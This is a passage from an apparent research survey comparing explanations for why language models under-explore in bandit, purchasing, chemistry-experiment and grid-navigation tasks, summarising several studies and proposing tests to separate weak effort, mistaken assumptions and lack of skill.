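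Most bandits are harder because their payoffs vary from one try to the next. If the player needed ten tries to tell whether B was good, N would have to exceed 20 with the first prior and 190 with the second. Mild pessimism can then justify greedy choice even in a game of 100 rounds.

Whether exploring little is sensible also depends on the scoring rule. If only the best single payoff counts, a player with at least two choices can take A once and B once without lowering its score, so even a tiny chance that B is good makes it worth trying. *Failing to Explore* told models in its search tasks that scoring worked this way and how many queries they had, so mistaken beliefs about the options are the main remaining explanation for the failures there.

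A short assumed decision horizon also explains early greed better than lasting greed. A player that expects each choice to be its last learns that it was wrong as the game continues. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 often stayed greedy through a 500-round game. For a short horizon to explain this, the model would have to keep expecting the game to end after being wrong hundreds of times. A pessimistic prior about B can persist that long, because a player that never tries B never sees evidence against the prior.

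### Why greed works when many options are good

Greedy choice can do well even in a long game if many options are nearly as good as the best one. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on a 2020 proof of this by Bayati and colleagues. In its setting, each option pays one coin with its own fixed probability. The proof requires that very good options are not too rare. For small ε, the share of options that pay with probability at least 1 − ε must be roughly proportional to ε. This holds when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case about ten of every 100 options pay at least 90% of the time.

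Suppose the greedy player stays with its current option when averages are tied. After trying every option once, it returns to one that paid, which has an average of 1, and stays until it fails to pay. The average then drops below 1, and the player moves to another option whose average is still 1. Poor options fail within a few tries, while one that pays 99% of the time lasts about 100 tries. Once every option has failed at least once, the player returns to the one with the longest run of successes.

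Each failure therefore sends the player to another option. An unlucky start for one good option does little damage, because others nearly as good remain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

$$m + \frac{T}{m}$$

The first term is the loss from trying every option once, and the second is the loss from settling on an option slightly worse than the best. With 100 options and 10,000 choices, both terms are 100. A greedy player stuck on the worse button of the two-button machine would lose about 1,000 coins over the same number of choices, because it has no third button to move to.

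Overman and Bayati extend the result to a player that chooses partly at random but increasingly favours options with higher averages as the game goes on. Early luck can leave such a player stuck on a bad option when there are few to choose from. When there are many, its regret grows at about the same rate as the greedy player's, because when it doesn't pick the option with the highest average, it usually picks another good one.

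Their simulations also included players that started with a prior for each option and did not begin by trying every option once. When there were many options, these players beat both UCB and Thompson sampling, even if the priors were inaccurate. Such a player keeps choosing an option until its average falls below what the player expects from an untried one, so it can leave many options untried. This resembles the behaviour of the Gemma 2 models that tried only some of the ten buttons and then kept to the best one they had found.

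These results show that exploring little can be a good habit, but they don't justify the failures on small bandits. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main test, only one of the five buttons was good. A model that assumed it could always find another good button would be wrong about the options there, but that mistake wouldn't show how hard it was trying.

### Option names as evidence about payoffs

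Language models can also form a prior from the words in the prompt. A standard bandit algorithm ignores option names, but a model choosing between "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" has a reason to favour one before seeing any payoff. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how strongly such names affect exploration.

The main bandit task had three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. The options had either random strings as names or names that suggested a ranking. The ranked names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", adjectives such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive", or descriptions that called for knowledge of the world. In the misleading version, the best and worst options swapped names. The prompt presented the task as a bandit, a choice of fields to farm, or recommending clothes to a customer. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran in reasoning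 mode, and OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, reasoned in writing before each choice.

The table shows the regret when each option always gave exactly its average reward. A score of 0 means always taking the best option, and 1 means always taking the worst. UCB scored 0.15 throughout, which is the regret from trying each option once and then taking the best one for the rest of a ten-choice game.

| Model | Task | Random strings | Rank names, helpful | Rank names, misleading |
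|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Bandit | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Bandit | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bandit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Qwen3-32B's results give the clearest support for the mistaken-assumptions explanation. When the options had random strings as names, it matched UCB almost exactly, so it was able to explore this bandit without encouragement. When the names suggested a ranking, it mostly chose the option called "Highest". A player that trusted the name would do the same however many choices it had, since its p for the other options would be close to zero. A lack of ability or a general lack of effort would not explain why the same model explored well under one set of names and hardly at all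 under another.

OLMo-3.1-32B explored poorly even with random strings as names, but did better when the prompt called the task a bandit. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly ignored the names, except in the clothing task with descriptions that drew on world knowledge, where its regret rose from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones. That task also included details about the customer and the climate, and Austin and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its prior as tasks become more complex.

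Models also explored more when the three average payoffs were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the gaps between the options were the same. In a further test, Austin and colleagues forced the first choice, set its payoff between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched on its next turn. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B switched much more often after a negative payoff. This is sensible for a player that expects payoffs to be positive, because a loss suggests that almost any other option would be better. A small gain can look acceptable to the same player even when it is the worst payoff available.

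The researchers treat any influence of the names as a departure from sound reward-driven choice. That standard is too strict for a player that can't know whether the names are informative. Names usually are informative outside a laboratory, and the researchers accept that knowledge of what they imply may be the reason for using a language model at all.

However, warning models that the names might be misleading tended to increase exploration only slightly. Models tried substantially more options when the prompt also told them to explore, but then they were no longer deciding for themselves whether to explore. If trust in the names fully explained the low exploration, the warning alone should have increased it more. Each condition had only ten runs, and the effects varied widely between models and tasks, so the size of the warning's effect is uncertain.

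Evidence on how firmly models hold their priors is also mixed. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) told models the starting odds of two urns and the colour of a ball drawn from one of them, then asked which urn it came from. The models gave more weight to the starting odds than to the ball's colour. But the belief measurements cited for the inability explanation are evidence against models being fixated on their priors.

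### How people play the same games

Models that explore little often earn more than people do on short bandits, so low exploration does not always come from weak effort or missing skill. In the Horizon task, a game that psychologists use to study exploration, the player sees four payoffs, either split evenly between two slot machines or mostly from one of them, and then makes either one or six choices. The one-choice version shows how a player exploits, and any extra exploration in the six-choice version shows that the player is taking the longer horizon into account.

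People explore more when they have six choices to make. They do this both by picking the machine they have seen less often (directed exploration) and by choosing less predictably (random exploration). Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the task to 35 models and compared seven well-known ones with people. Nearly all of the seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, earned more than people, yet most showed little exploration of either kind.

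The high earnings suggest that exploring little is a reasonable policy in this game, where the player begins with four free observations. The prompt stated whether one choice or six remained, and most models hardly explored more with six. This is some evidence against the idea that models explore little only because they lack information about the decision horizon. Their behavior may reflect a correct estimate that more exploration wasn't worthwhile, or the stated number may have had no effect on their choices. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

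*Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) tested changes to the prompt, and the results favour the first reading. A hint to pick the less-tried machine made GPT-3.5 do worse than random choice, while a hint to compare the average payoffs made it do better than people. Small prompt changes could also make older OpenAI models improve over the six choices as people do, with high regret at first and lower regret later. This pattern is weak evidence of planned exploration, because raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, also strengthened it by making the early choices worse.

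*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on two longer bandit tasks. The first had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. People chose the option with the higher average payoff so far 89% of the time, compared with 91% for the UCB algorithm and between 84% and 96% for the models. Regret was low for all, and differed by about one poor choice per game.

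Similar totals came from different ways of exploring. Without reasoning, the models explored more randomly than people and sought out uncertain options less. Reasoning before each choice generally reduced the randomness and increased directed exploration. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini did more directed exploration than people. Zhang and colleagues then extended the game to 300 rounds for the models, and those with the strongest reasoning settings had regret close to UCB's.

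Reasoning adds no facts about the task, but it could correct a mistaken assumption that few rounds remain. The improvement therefore fits this explanation, and it fits the other two equally well.

Some models in the longer game had the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated how quickly the randomness in each model's choices faded as it gained experience with the options. It faded too quickly in o3-mini, which is under-exploration, and hardly at all in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The mistaken-assumptions explanation does not cover the latter two models, because when payoffs are fixed, no assumption about the number of rounds makes it sensible to keep choosing at random between options the player already knows well.

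The second bandit had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so a player had to keep checking the ones it had abandoned. People had the lowest regret. Reasoning reduced the models' regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people and beat the standard algorithms. But even the reasoning models did almost no directed exploration.

The models' and UCB's rates of exploitation both peaked around round 50, while people's stayed fairly steady. The researchers take this as a sign that the models and UCB both assumed that payoffs were fixed until they had seen enough evidence of change. UCB does assume this, because it gives all past payoffs equal weight. If the models did too, their early commitment was sensible given that assumption, even though the payoffs in this game changed. The evidence that they did is indirect, since it rests on the shape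 of one curve and on 15 runs per model.

### Telling a model how long it has

A more direct test is to supply the facts that a model may have guessed wrongly. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2026) does this with a purchasing task. The model has a budget and a menu of product bundles, and must find the purchase that supports the most workers. It isn't told how useful each product is. After each of 100 attempts, it receives the number of workers its plan would support. Its score is the number supported by its best plan, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

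The standard prompt tells the model to use trial and error and "thoroughly explore all possible options", but it doesn't give the number of attempts. In one variation, the researchers added that there would be 100 attempts and that the model could check how many remained. In another, they also added that only the best plan would count. They ran both variations in March 2025 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had explored the least of the models without a reasoning mode they had tested by then. Each condition had 12 problems at each of three difficulty levels. The exploration rate is the share of proposed plans that were distinct, counted until the model found the best possible plan, if it did.

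| Information in the prompt | Exploration rate: basic | medium | hard | Score: basic | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 62.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| 100 attempts | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 47.3 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| 100 attempts, only the best counts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 50.3 | 20.4 | 11.1 |

The added facts did not consistently increase exploration. On the basic problems, the exploration rate was 0.27 with the standard prompt, 0.23 when the prompt also gave the number of attempts, and 0.28 when it gave both the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The rate fell on the medium problems and rose on the hard ones. Averaged over the three levels, the rates for the three prompts were 0.36, 0.30 and 0.36. All six scores fell, though Fish and colleagues report that the decline was not statistically significant. They conclude that the low exploration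 rates cannot be due only to the models not knowing facts such as the decision horizon.

The scoring rule makes this result harder to explain with a pessimistic prior. The same plan always supports the same number of workers, so repeating it reveals nothing new and can't raise the best result. Trying a new plan uses only one of the 100 attempts. A player that knew this would have a reason to repeat old plans only if it was certain that it couldn't do better, or if it cared about something else, such as saving effort. The second reason is a competing goal, which belongs to the case for weak pursuit.

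The test still doesn't rule out one mistaken belief a model could hold, that the same plan might give a different result next time. The set-up may also have encouraged repetition. Each attempt took place in a new conversation, so a model that didn't look up its earlier plans or read its notes might resubmit an old one by accident.

The result also comes from one older model, and newer ones behaved differently with the standard prompt. Fish and colleagues compared reasoning models released up to November 2025. On the medium and hard problems, o3-mini explored less than its successor o4-mini, which explored less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The prompt always encouraged exploration but never stated the number of attempts, so the newer models explored more without the information whose absence was supposed to explain low exploration.

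The models may explore more because they guess the length of the task better, or because they have learned to explore whatever its length. Either way, the researchers found no clear relationship between exploration rates and scores. Trying many plans is of limited use to a model that chooses them badly. The researchers regard the increase in exploration as a change in the models' tendencies, separate from their ability at the task.

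### Habits from short tasks

A defender of the mistaken-assumptions explanation can reply that a model may not act on a fact stated in its prompt. If it learned mainly from tasks that ended after a few steps, it may have learned to choose in a way that suits short tasks, and one sentence telling it that it has 100 attempts might not undo this. This reply fits the weak effect of the warning about misleading names, and the small change in behaviour in the Horizon task when there were six choices instead of one.

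The reply also changes the explanation from belief to habit. Exploiting is sensible for a model that believes it has one choice left, but a model that knows it has 100 attempts and plays as though it had one is not acting sensibly on its own beliefs, even if the habit once served it well. The failure is closer to weak pursuit if the model could override the habit but doesn't, and closer to inability if it can't use the stated number of attempts to change how it plays.

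Researchers can test the reply as long as they can vary the cause of the habit. If the reply is right, training on longer tasks should increase exploration on new tasks, including those whose prompts don't state a length. Models should also explore too little mainly in tasks longer than those they trained on. If the habit is only partial, models should still respond somewhat to the stated number of attempts, so they should at least explore more when a prompt allows 300 attempts than when it allows 3.

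Researchers can also stop a model partway through a run and ask how many attempts remain and how likely an untried option is to beat the best one so far. If it answers that two attempts remain, or that nothing better exists, that supports the mistaken-assumptions explanation. If it instead answers 80 attempts and a 30% chance but keeps repeating its old choice, it would be acting against its stated beliefs. In the example with options A and B, a 30% chance would make B worth trying with as few as three choices left.

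A defender could still say that the model's real assumptions differ from the ones it states. That claim is testable only if the hidden assumptions also show up somewhere else, for example in the model's internal activity or in how it plans other long tasks. If the only evidence for them is the failure to explore, every such failure would count as proof of a hidden short decision horizon or pessimistic prior, and no result could count against the explanation. The purchasing test does not settle whether the explanation is testable for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because it compared exploration rates and scores without measuring what the model expected from its remaining attempts.

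## The case that models lack the ability to explore well

According to the inability explanation, models try to explore but lack the skill to choose informative actions. A model may fail in this way even when it tracks how many attempts it has left. On a bandit with five buttons, a neglected option is easy to find because the prompt lists all five. Searching through thousands of chemical recipes is harder because the model has to work out which untried recipes would be most informative.

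### Choosing chemistry experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose experiments from seven datasets on proteins, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials, peptides and catalysts. Each dataset records the outcomes of most or all of its possible experiments, so the researchers could look up a result instead of running the experiment.

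One dataset contains 1,728 recipes for a reaction, each combining a base, a ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. The model could test five recipes in each of ten rounds. The prompt stated the current round and the number of tests remaining, so poor exploration here is unlikely to result from the model misjudging how much testing it had left.

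Akke and colleagues compared the language models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for planning costly experiments. After each round, a statistical model predicts the outcome of every untested recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A separate rule picks the next batch. Suppose one recipe has a predicted yield of 70%, with an uncertainty of 5 points, and another has a predicted yield of 60%, with an uncertainty of 15 points. A greedy rule picks the 70% recipe. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, at the setting in this study, adds twice the uncertainty to each prediction. The scores become 80 and 90, so it picks the 60% recipe. The researchers use such rules to diagnose the language models' choices and don't claim that any of them is the best possible. They also included directed evolution, which makes no predictions and randomly changes one component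 of the best recipe so far.

Each model received three versions of the prompt. The default version gave real chemical names and properties. The alias version generally kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The blind version removed the chemistry and presented the options as cars, trees and animals. If a model explored poorly only because of what it believed about particular chemicals, it should explore well in the blind version.

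Chemical knowledge helped on average, but unreliably. Its advantage over the blind version was about one round of experiments, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 2.6 rounds. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets and fell short of it on others. No set-up clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven datasets.

### A preference for familiar recipes

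Scores like these can't show how a model chooses, so Akke and colleagues split each choice into a value-seeking part and an uncertainty-seeking part. They assumed that the probability of choosing recipe x follows

$$P(x) \propto e^{V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)}$$

where μ(x) is the predicted outcome of the recipe and σ(x) the uncertainty of that prediction, both measured in standard deviations. They then found the weights V and U that best fit the choices. A high V means that the chooser favours recipes with good predicted outcomes. A positive U means that it favours uncertain recipes, and a negative U means that it avoids them.

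For the models in reasoning mode, U was around −2.8, which means that between two recipes with the same predicted outcome, they were about 16 times less likely to choose one whose uncertainty was a standard deviation higher. All the statistical methods that make predictions, including the greedy one, avoided uncertainty less. The uncertainty estimates come from one fixed statistical model, and a language model may have good reason to be more confident about some recipes. But the avoidance was about as strong in the blind version, where the models had no chemical knowledge to draw on.

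The models also stayed close to what they had already tested. Their proposals shared more components with earlier recipes than the proposals of any statistical method except directed evolution. Reasoning mode made them stay even closer. Qwen2.5-7B's queries on HillSearch clustered similarly.

### Stated intentions and actual choices

Models might stay close to familiar recipes because they prefer to exploit. To check this, Akke and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer. It found that 92% of the traces invoked exploration. For 94% of the exploratory ideas in the traces, the model then included in its batch at least one ingredient or setting that the idea named.

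GPT-5-mini also scored how strongly each trace leaned towards exploring, and the researchers compared this score with three properties of the batch:

- Novelty is the share of a recipe's components that differ from the most similar recipe already tested.
- Rarity is how seldom the recipe's ingredients and settings had appeared in earlier tests.
- Coverage gain is the share of all ingredients and settings that the batch tried for the first time.

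The models' stated intent to explore did not track novelty or rarity, and tracked coverage gain only weakly. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely try to explore but can't identify the informative recipes. This failure would differ from the knowing-doing gap.

The claim that the model is sincere depends on traces that the prompt may have shaped. The prompt described the task as active learning, called for "well-reasoned hypotheses to maximize discovery potential" and asked the model to explain its strategy. A model given such a prompt would naturally talk about exploration, whether or not exploration guided its choice.

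The models may also have explored in a way that two of the three measures barely capture. A model that puts an untested solvent into its best recipe is exploring, but it changes only one of the five components, so novelty is only 0.2. Coverage gain does count the new solvent, and it is the only measure that rose with stated intent. On this reading, the models explored, but only one ingredient at a time and always near the best recipe so far. That may still be poor exploration when the best result needs several changes at once.

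Errors in the intent scores could also hide a real link. Other models' scores broadly agreed with GPT-5-mini's, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.83, but they might contain the same errors. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated only weakly (0.24) with a separate count of exploratory ideas in the same traces. But measurement error cannot be the whole explanation, because the same scores tracked all three measures when the models had a statistical tool.

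### Attachment to context and overreaction

Akke and colleagues propose that the models stay close to the data in their prompt, which lists every recipe tested so far. The models base their next proposals on that list. Informative recipes are mostly unlike anything on it, so the models rarely propose them.

A model fixated on its prior would also make clustered choices, since it would keep testing the chemicals it trusted from the start. The researchers therefore measured how the models' beliefs changed. GPT-5-mini read each trace and estimated the probability that the model gave each ingredient of being part of the best recipe. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of belief, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident. If b is its belief after round t, then on average

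$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} - b_t] = 0$$

given everything it knows at round t. If strong beliefs tend to fall back and weak ones tend to rise, the agent has been overreacting to new results. If strong beliefs tend to become even stronger, it is entrenched in its prior.

A second test compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. For a rational agent, the two quantities are equal on average over many runs, so too much movement is a sign of overreaction. Suppose an agent gives two ligands equal chances of being the better one, and an experiment shifts its belief to 90% for one of them. Movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Uncertainty, measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, also falls by 0.32, from 0.50 to 0.18. If the next result shifts the belief to 90% for the other ligand, total movement rises to 1.60,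 but uncertainty is still only 0.32 below its starting level.

Akke and colleagues found overreaction on both tests, in every model, dataset and prompt version where they could measure beliefs. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first round of results as after later ones. Errors in measuring beliefs can make even a rational agent seem to overreact, so the researchers corrected for these errors and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. They got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices alone, so it doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5-mini's reading of the traces.

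Overreaction is evidence against one form of the mistaken-assumptions explanation, in which models stop exploring because they hold firmly to a pessimistic prior. Priors may still mislead models in other ways. GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand for the reaction described above in 48.5% of its selections with the blind prompt, but in only 5.6% with the default prompt. With real names, it mostly chose X-Phos, a much better-known ligand. Overreaction is itself partly a mistaken assumption, since a model that treats five results as more informative than they are will see less reason to explore. But attachment to context also predicts that removing the list of past results will change what the model chooses.

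### An instruction, a tool and a missing history

If the models only lacked encouragement, an instruction to explore should help. Akke and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and how it might reduce uncertainty for later rounds. The models avoided uncertain recipes slightly less, but novelty, rarity and coverage gain did not measurably change. The researchers tried only one wording, so a more concrete instruction might work better.

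They then gave the models a tool that runs the statistical method. The models could choose a greedy or an uncertainty-seeking rule, exclude ingredients, and pick their final batch from the tool's suggestions. This moved U about halfway towards that of the uncertainty-seeking methods, but novelty only matched that of the greedy method. The tool did not reliably improve performance.

Finally, the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and stopped the model from excluding ingredients through the tool. The tool still learned from past results, but the model no longer saw them. U then reached about the same level as for Thompson sampling, and stated intent tracked the novelty and rarity of the choices more closely. When the researchers tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the list had most of the effect.

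Removing the list only partly restored exploration. Akke and colleagues report novelty relative to random choice, so a score of zero means a recipe is as novel as a randomly chosen one. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, removing the list raised novelty from about −0.30 to about −0.25, roughly the greedy method's score. UCB scores about −0.15.

The tool also did much of the searching. Once the list was gone, the model mainly decided which rule to run and which of the suggested recipes to keep. A model that writes that it wants to explore and then selects UCB will get uncertain recipes without finding any itself. The result therefore shows that models can decide to explore and can delegate the search, but not that they can find informative recipes on their own once the list is gone. They may have that skill but fail to use it when the list is present, or they may lack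 it and depend on the tool.

Removing the list had no detectable effect on performance either. Staying near known recipes may even work well for some of these datasets, where good recipes resemble each other. So this experiment does not show that more exploration would have helped achieve the goal.

### Too much re-testing, or too little

Attachment to past results could also lead a model to repeat old tests. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how often this happens when results are noisy. The candidates are four-letter strings, each with a hidden value. A campaign allows 60 measurements in 15 rounds. Each reading has a random error of about 7%, so a high reading can come from a good candidate or from luck. Only 7% of candidates work. The environment rejects orders for the others, and the model loses a measurement if three replacements in a row also fail.

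Re-testing a promising candidate also gathers information, so the question is whether models gather the right kind. Karim and Keon compared the models with simple rules. The guessing rule repeats its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and spends the remaining measurements on new candidates one letter away from it. They chose the number of repeats that worked best on each set of candidates, an advantage the models did not have. The table shows results on an artificial set of candidates and on real data for the protein GB1, with the amino acids renamed to prevent recall. The best possible final value is 8.76 on both.

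| Chooser | Artificial set: repeats | Artificial set: final value | GB1: repeats | GB1: final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-measured the same candidates too often. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated measurements too rarely on the artificial set. It tried as many good candidates there as the guessing rule but often chose the wrong one, and in 78% of those campaigns it had measured its final choice only once. Karim and Keon replayed these campaigns using the last round to re-test the top three candidates,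 which recovered about 23% of what the model had lost by choosing badly among the candidates it had measured.

Karim and Keon gave different kinds of help to the three models that repeated too many tests. A tidy summary of all readings so far and a note on how values depend on the letters changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates selected by a simple statistical model cut the share of repeats by 18 to 31 points. On GB1, the list also raised the final values of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. They conclude that these models repeat tests because they run short of new candidates worth trying.

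Other results from the same study make a simple lack of skill a less convincing explanation. When the three models named new candidates, the environment rejected 72% of them, compared with 74% for the guessing rule. The models were about as good as the rule at finding candidates that worked, but they tried far fewer. Even when rejections were free, repeats stayed at 75% or more in all the conditions tested. In a separate one-round test, every candidate was valid and the prompt stated that readings were exact, so a repeat could reveal nothing. Between 24% and 56% of the models' measurements were still repeats, which a shortage of workable candidates can't explain. The list may help partly because it reminds the model to try something new or saves it the effort of thinking of a new candidate.

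The runs with reasoning turned on are better evidence that the models lack a skill. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated themselves less and tried four to seven more candidates per campaign, but their final choices got worse, mainly because the best candidates they measured were worse. The extra exploration did not help because the models chose poor candidates to try. The main runs had reasoning off or at its lowest setting and provided no tools, so agents with more support may not repeat themselves as often as the models did there.

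### Going in circles on a map

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that doesn't require interpreting intentions. The models move through a grid of squares to find and complete a set of tasks, some of which can be completed only after others. A model learns what a square contains only by entering it. The tasks have meaningless code names, so general knowledge about cooking or programming doesn't help.

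At each step, the method lists the squares worth heading for. These are the unvisited squares next to the known area and the locations of tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final task is ready, only its location counts. A step that brings the model no closer to any listed square is an error. This rule alone would miss a model that paces up and down a corridor with unexplored squares at both ends, because each step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore keeps a score for the moves made since the model last entered a new square or completed a task:

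$$S = c + e + n$$

Here c is the number of closed loops in the path, e counts crossings of the same boundary between squares after the second, and n counts visits to the same square after the second. In the corridor, the third crossing of the same boundary raises S. If several squares are worth heading for, a step that raises S is an error even if it brings the model closer to one of them. An error is an exploration error if the model needed to find something new, an exploitation error if it needed to act on what it had found, and both if either would have helped.

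These errors are hard to attribute to mistaken assumptions. A pessimistic prior or a short decision horizon could justify going straight to a known task, but not walking in circles.

Across 13 models, exploration error on a logarithmic scale accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. The link is strong partly because the design requires a model to discover tasks before it can complete them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, so any general inability to explore does not extend to this kind of map.

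GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs with the standard prompt. Adding an instruction to prioritise exploration raised this to 80%, so some of its failures did not come from lack of ability. Giving it an organised record of the map and tasks, including the squares it had not yet visited, raised success to 93%. The same record raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success from 52% to 89% and cut its exploration error from 0.172 to 0.030. Without the record, the models had to reconstruct the map from a long series of moves, and these gains suggest they did this poorly.

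### Finding what is missing from the record

Several of the aids that helped most showed the model what it had not yet tried. Park and colleagues' record included the unvisited squares, Karim and Keon's list named untried candidates, and Akke and colleagues' tool suggested untested recipes. The best summaries in JafariRaviz and colleagues' HillSearch test pointed out the unexplored gaps. By contrast, Karim and Keon's tidy summary, which covered only the candidates that a model had already measured, hardly changed the share of repeats. The difficult step may be working out from a record of past attempts what has not been tried.

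The failing may be narrower than a general inability to explore. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models were useful for suggesting which options to explore in large sets of options with meaningful names, but worse than simple linear regression at using past results to choose the best option. The failing may also depend on general ability. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward lost by failing to discover good options from the reward lost by using discoveries badly, and reports that models with stronger language and reasoning abilities tend to explore better.

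If a model explores well after someone shortens or reorganises its history, it may already have had the skill, and the raw history was interfering with it. If it explores well only when another program names the untried options, it may lack the skill altogether. An agent working alone from a long raw history would explore poorly in both cases, but a better way of storing that history would be enough to fix the problem only in the first.

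Neither version easily explains the failures on small bandits, including the knowing-doing gap in Schmied and colleagues' UCB test. Lack of skill at finding informative actions is a more plausible cause of failure with thousands of options than with five.

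## What evidence can separate the three explanations

A model that keeps pressing one button might not care much about the coins, might expect the game to end soon, or might be unable to work out what else to try. Its presses look the same in each case, and watching it for longer may not help, because many combinations of goals, beliefs and abilities can produce the same behaviour.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

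Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a machine that tries to work out what a person wants by watching what they do. They divide the person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns that reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

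$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors, so mistaken assumptions and lack of skill both belong to it. Weak pursuit could belong to either the planner or the agent's values, since a model might plan carelessly or might value finishing early.

An observer sees only the policy, π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so observing the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

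Suppose a player on the two-button machine always presses B, although A pays more. The player might want coins and explore badly, which is the ordinary reading. It might want to press B and choose perfectly. It might hate pressing B and always choose the worst action by its own standards. Or it might want nothing and press B by reflex. All four explanations predict the same presses in every future game, so further observation can't separate them.

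Preferring the simplest account doesn't reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. The three strange accounts need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. They argue that the accounts people find reasonable are more complex. Reversing both parts of a reasonable account, so that the agent has the opposite goal and plans against it, also adds almost nothing to its length. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest.

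People still judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Experiments on language models need such assumptions too. If a researcher adds the number of rounds to a prompt and the model explores more, the natural conclusion is that the model had misjudged the number. This assumes that the model believed the stated number and didn't read it as a hint to explore.

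### Changing one part of the task

With assumptions of this kind, the three explanations predict different responses to changes in the task.

| Change | Weak pursuit | Mistaken assumptions | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the decision horizon | Little change | More exploration, if the model had assumed a shorter horizon | Little change, or more attempts without better results |
| Raise the stakes | More exploration and better results | Little change, if all payoffs rise by the same factor | Little change |
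| Order exploration | More exploration and better results | Some increase, if the model takes the order as a hint about the task | Attempts to explore, but with poorly chosen actions |
| Supply uncertainty estimates | Little change, unless they save effort | More exploration, if they contradict the model's prior | Better-chosen actions |
| Trim the context | Little change | Little change, unless the removed text supported the assumption | Better-chosen actions, if the long history was the obstacle |

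Raising the stakes is the most direct test of weak pursuit. In the earlier example with options A and B, B was worth trying only in a game of more than two choices, and multiplying every payoff by ten would not change that. Higher stakes therefore give a new reason to explore to a player that was saving effort, but not to one with mistaken assumptions. Everitt and colleagues' motivational prompts come close to this test, but a prompt stressing the importance of the task might also make a model reason for longer, which could help a model that lacks skill.

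When researchers tell a model to explore, they need to measure both how many distinct options it tries and how good its results are. A model that lacks skill may comply by trying many useless options. The number of options would then rise just as it would for a capable model that had not been making a full effort before, so the count alone can't distinguish the two.

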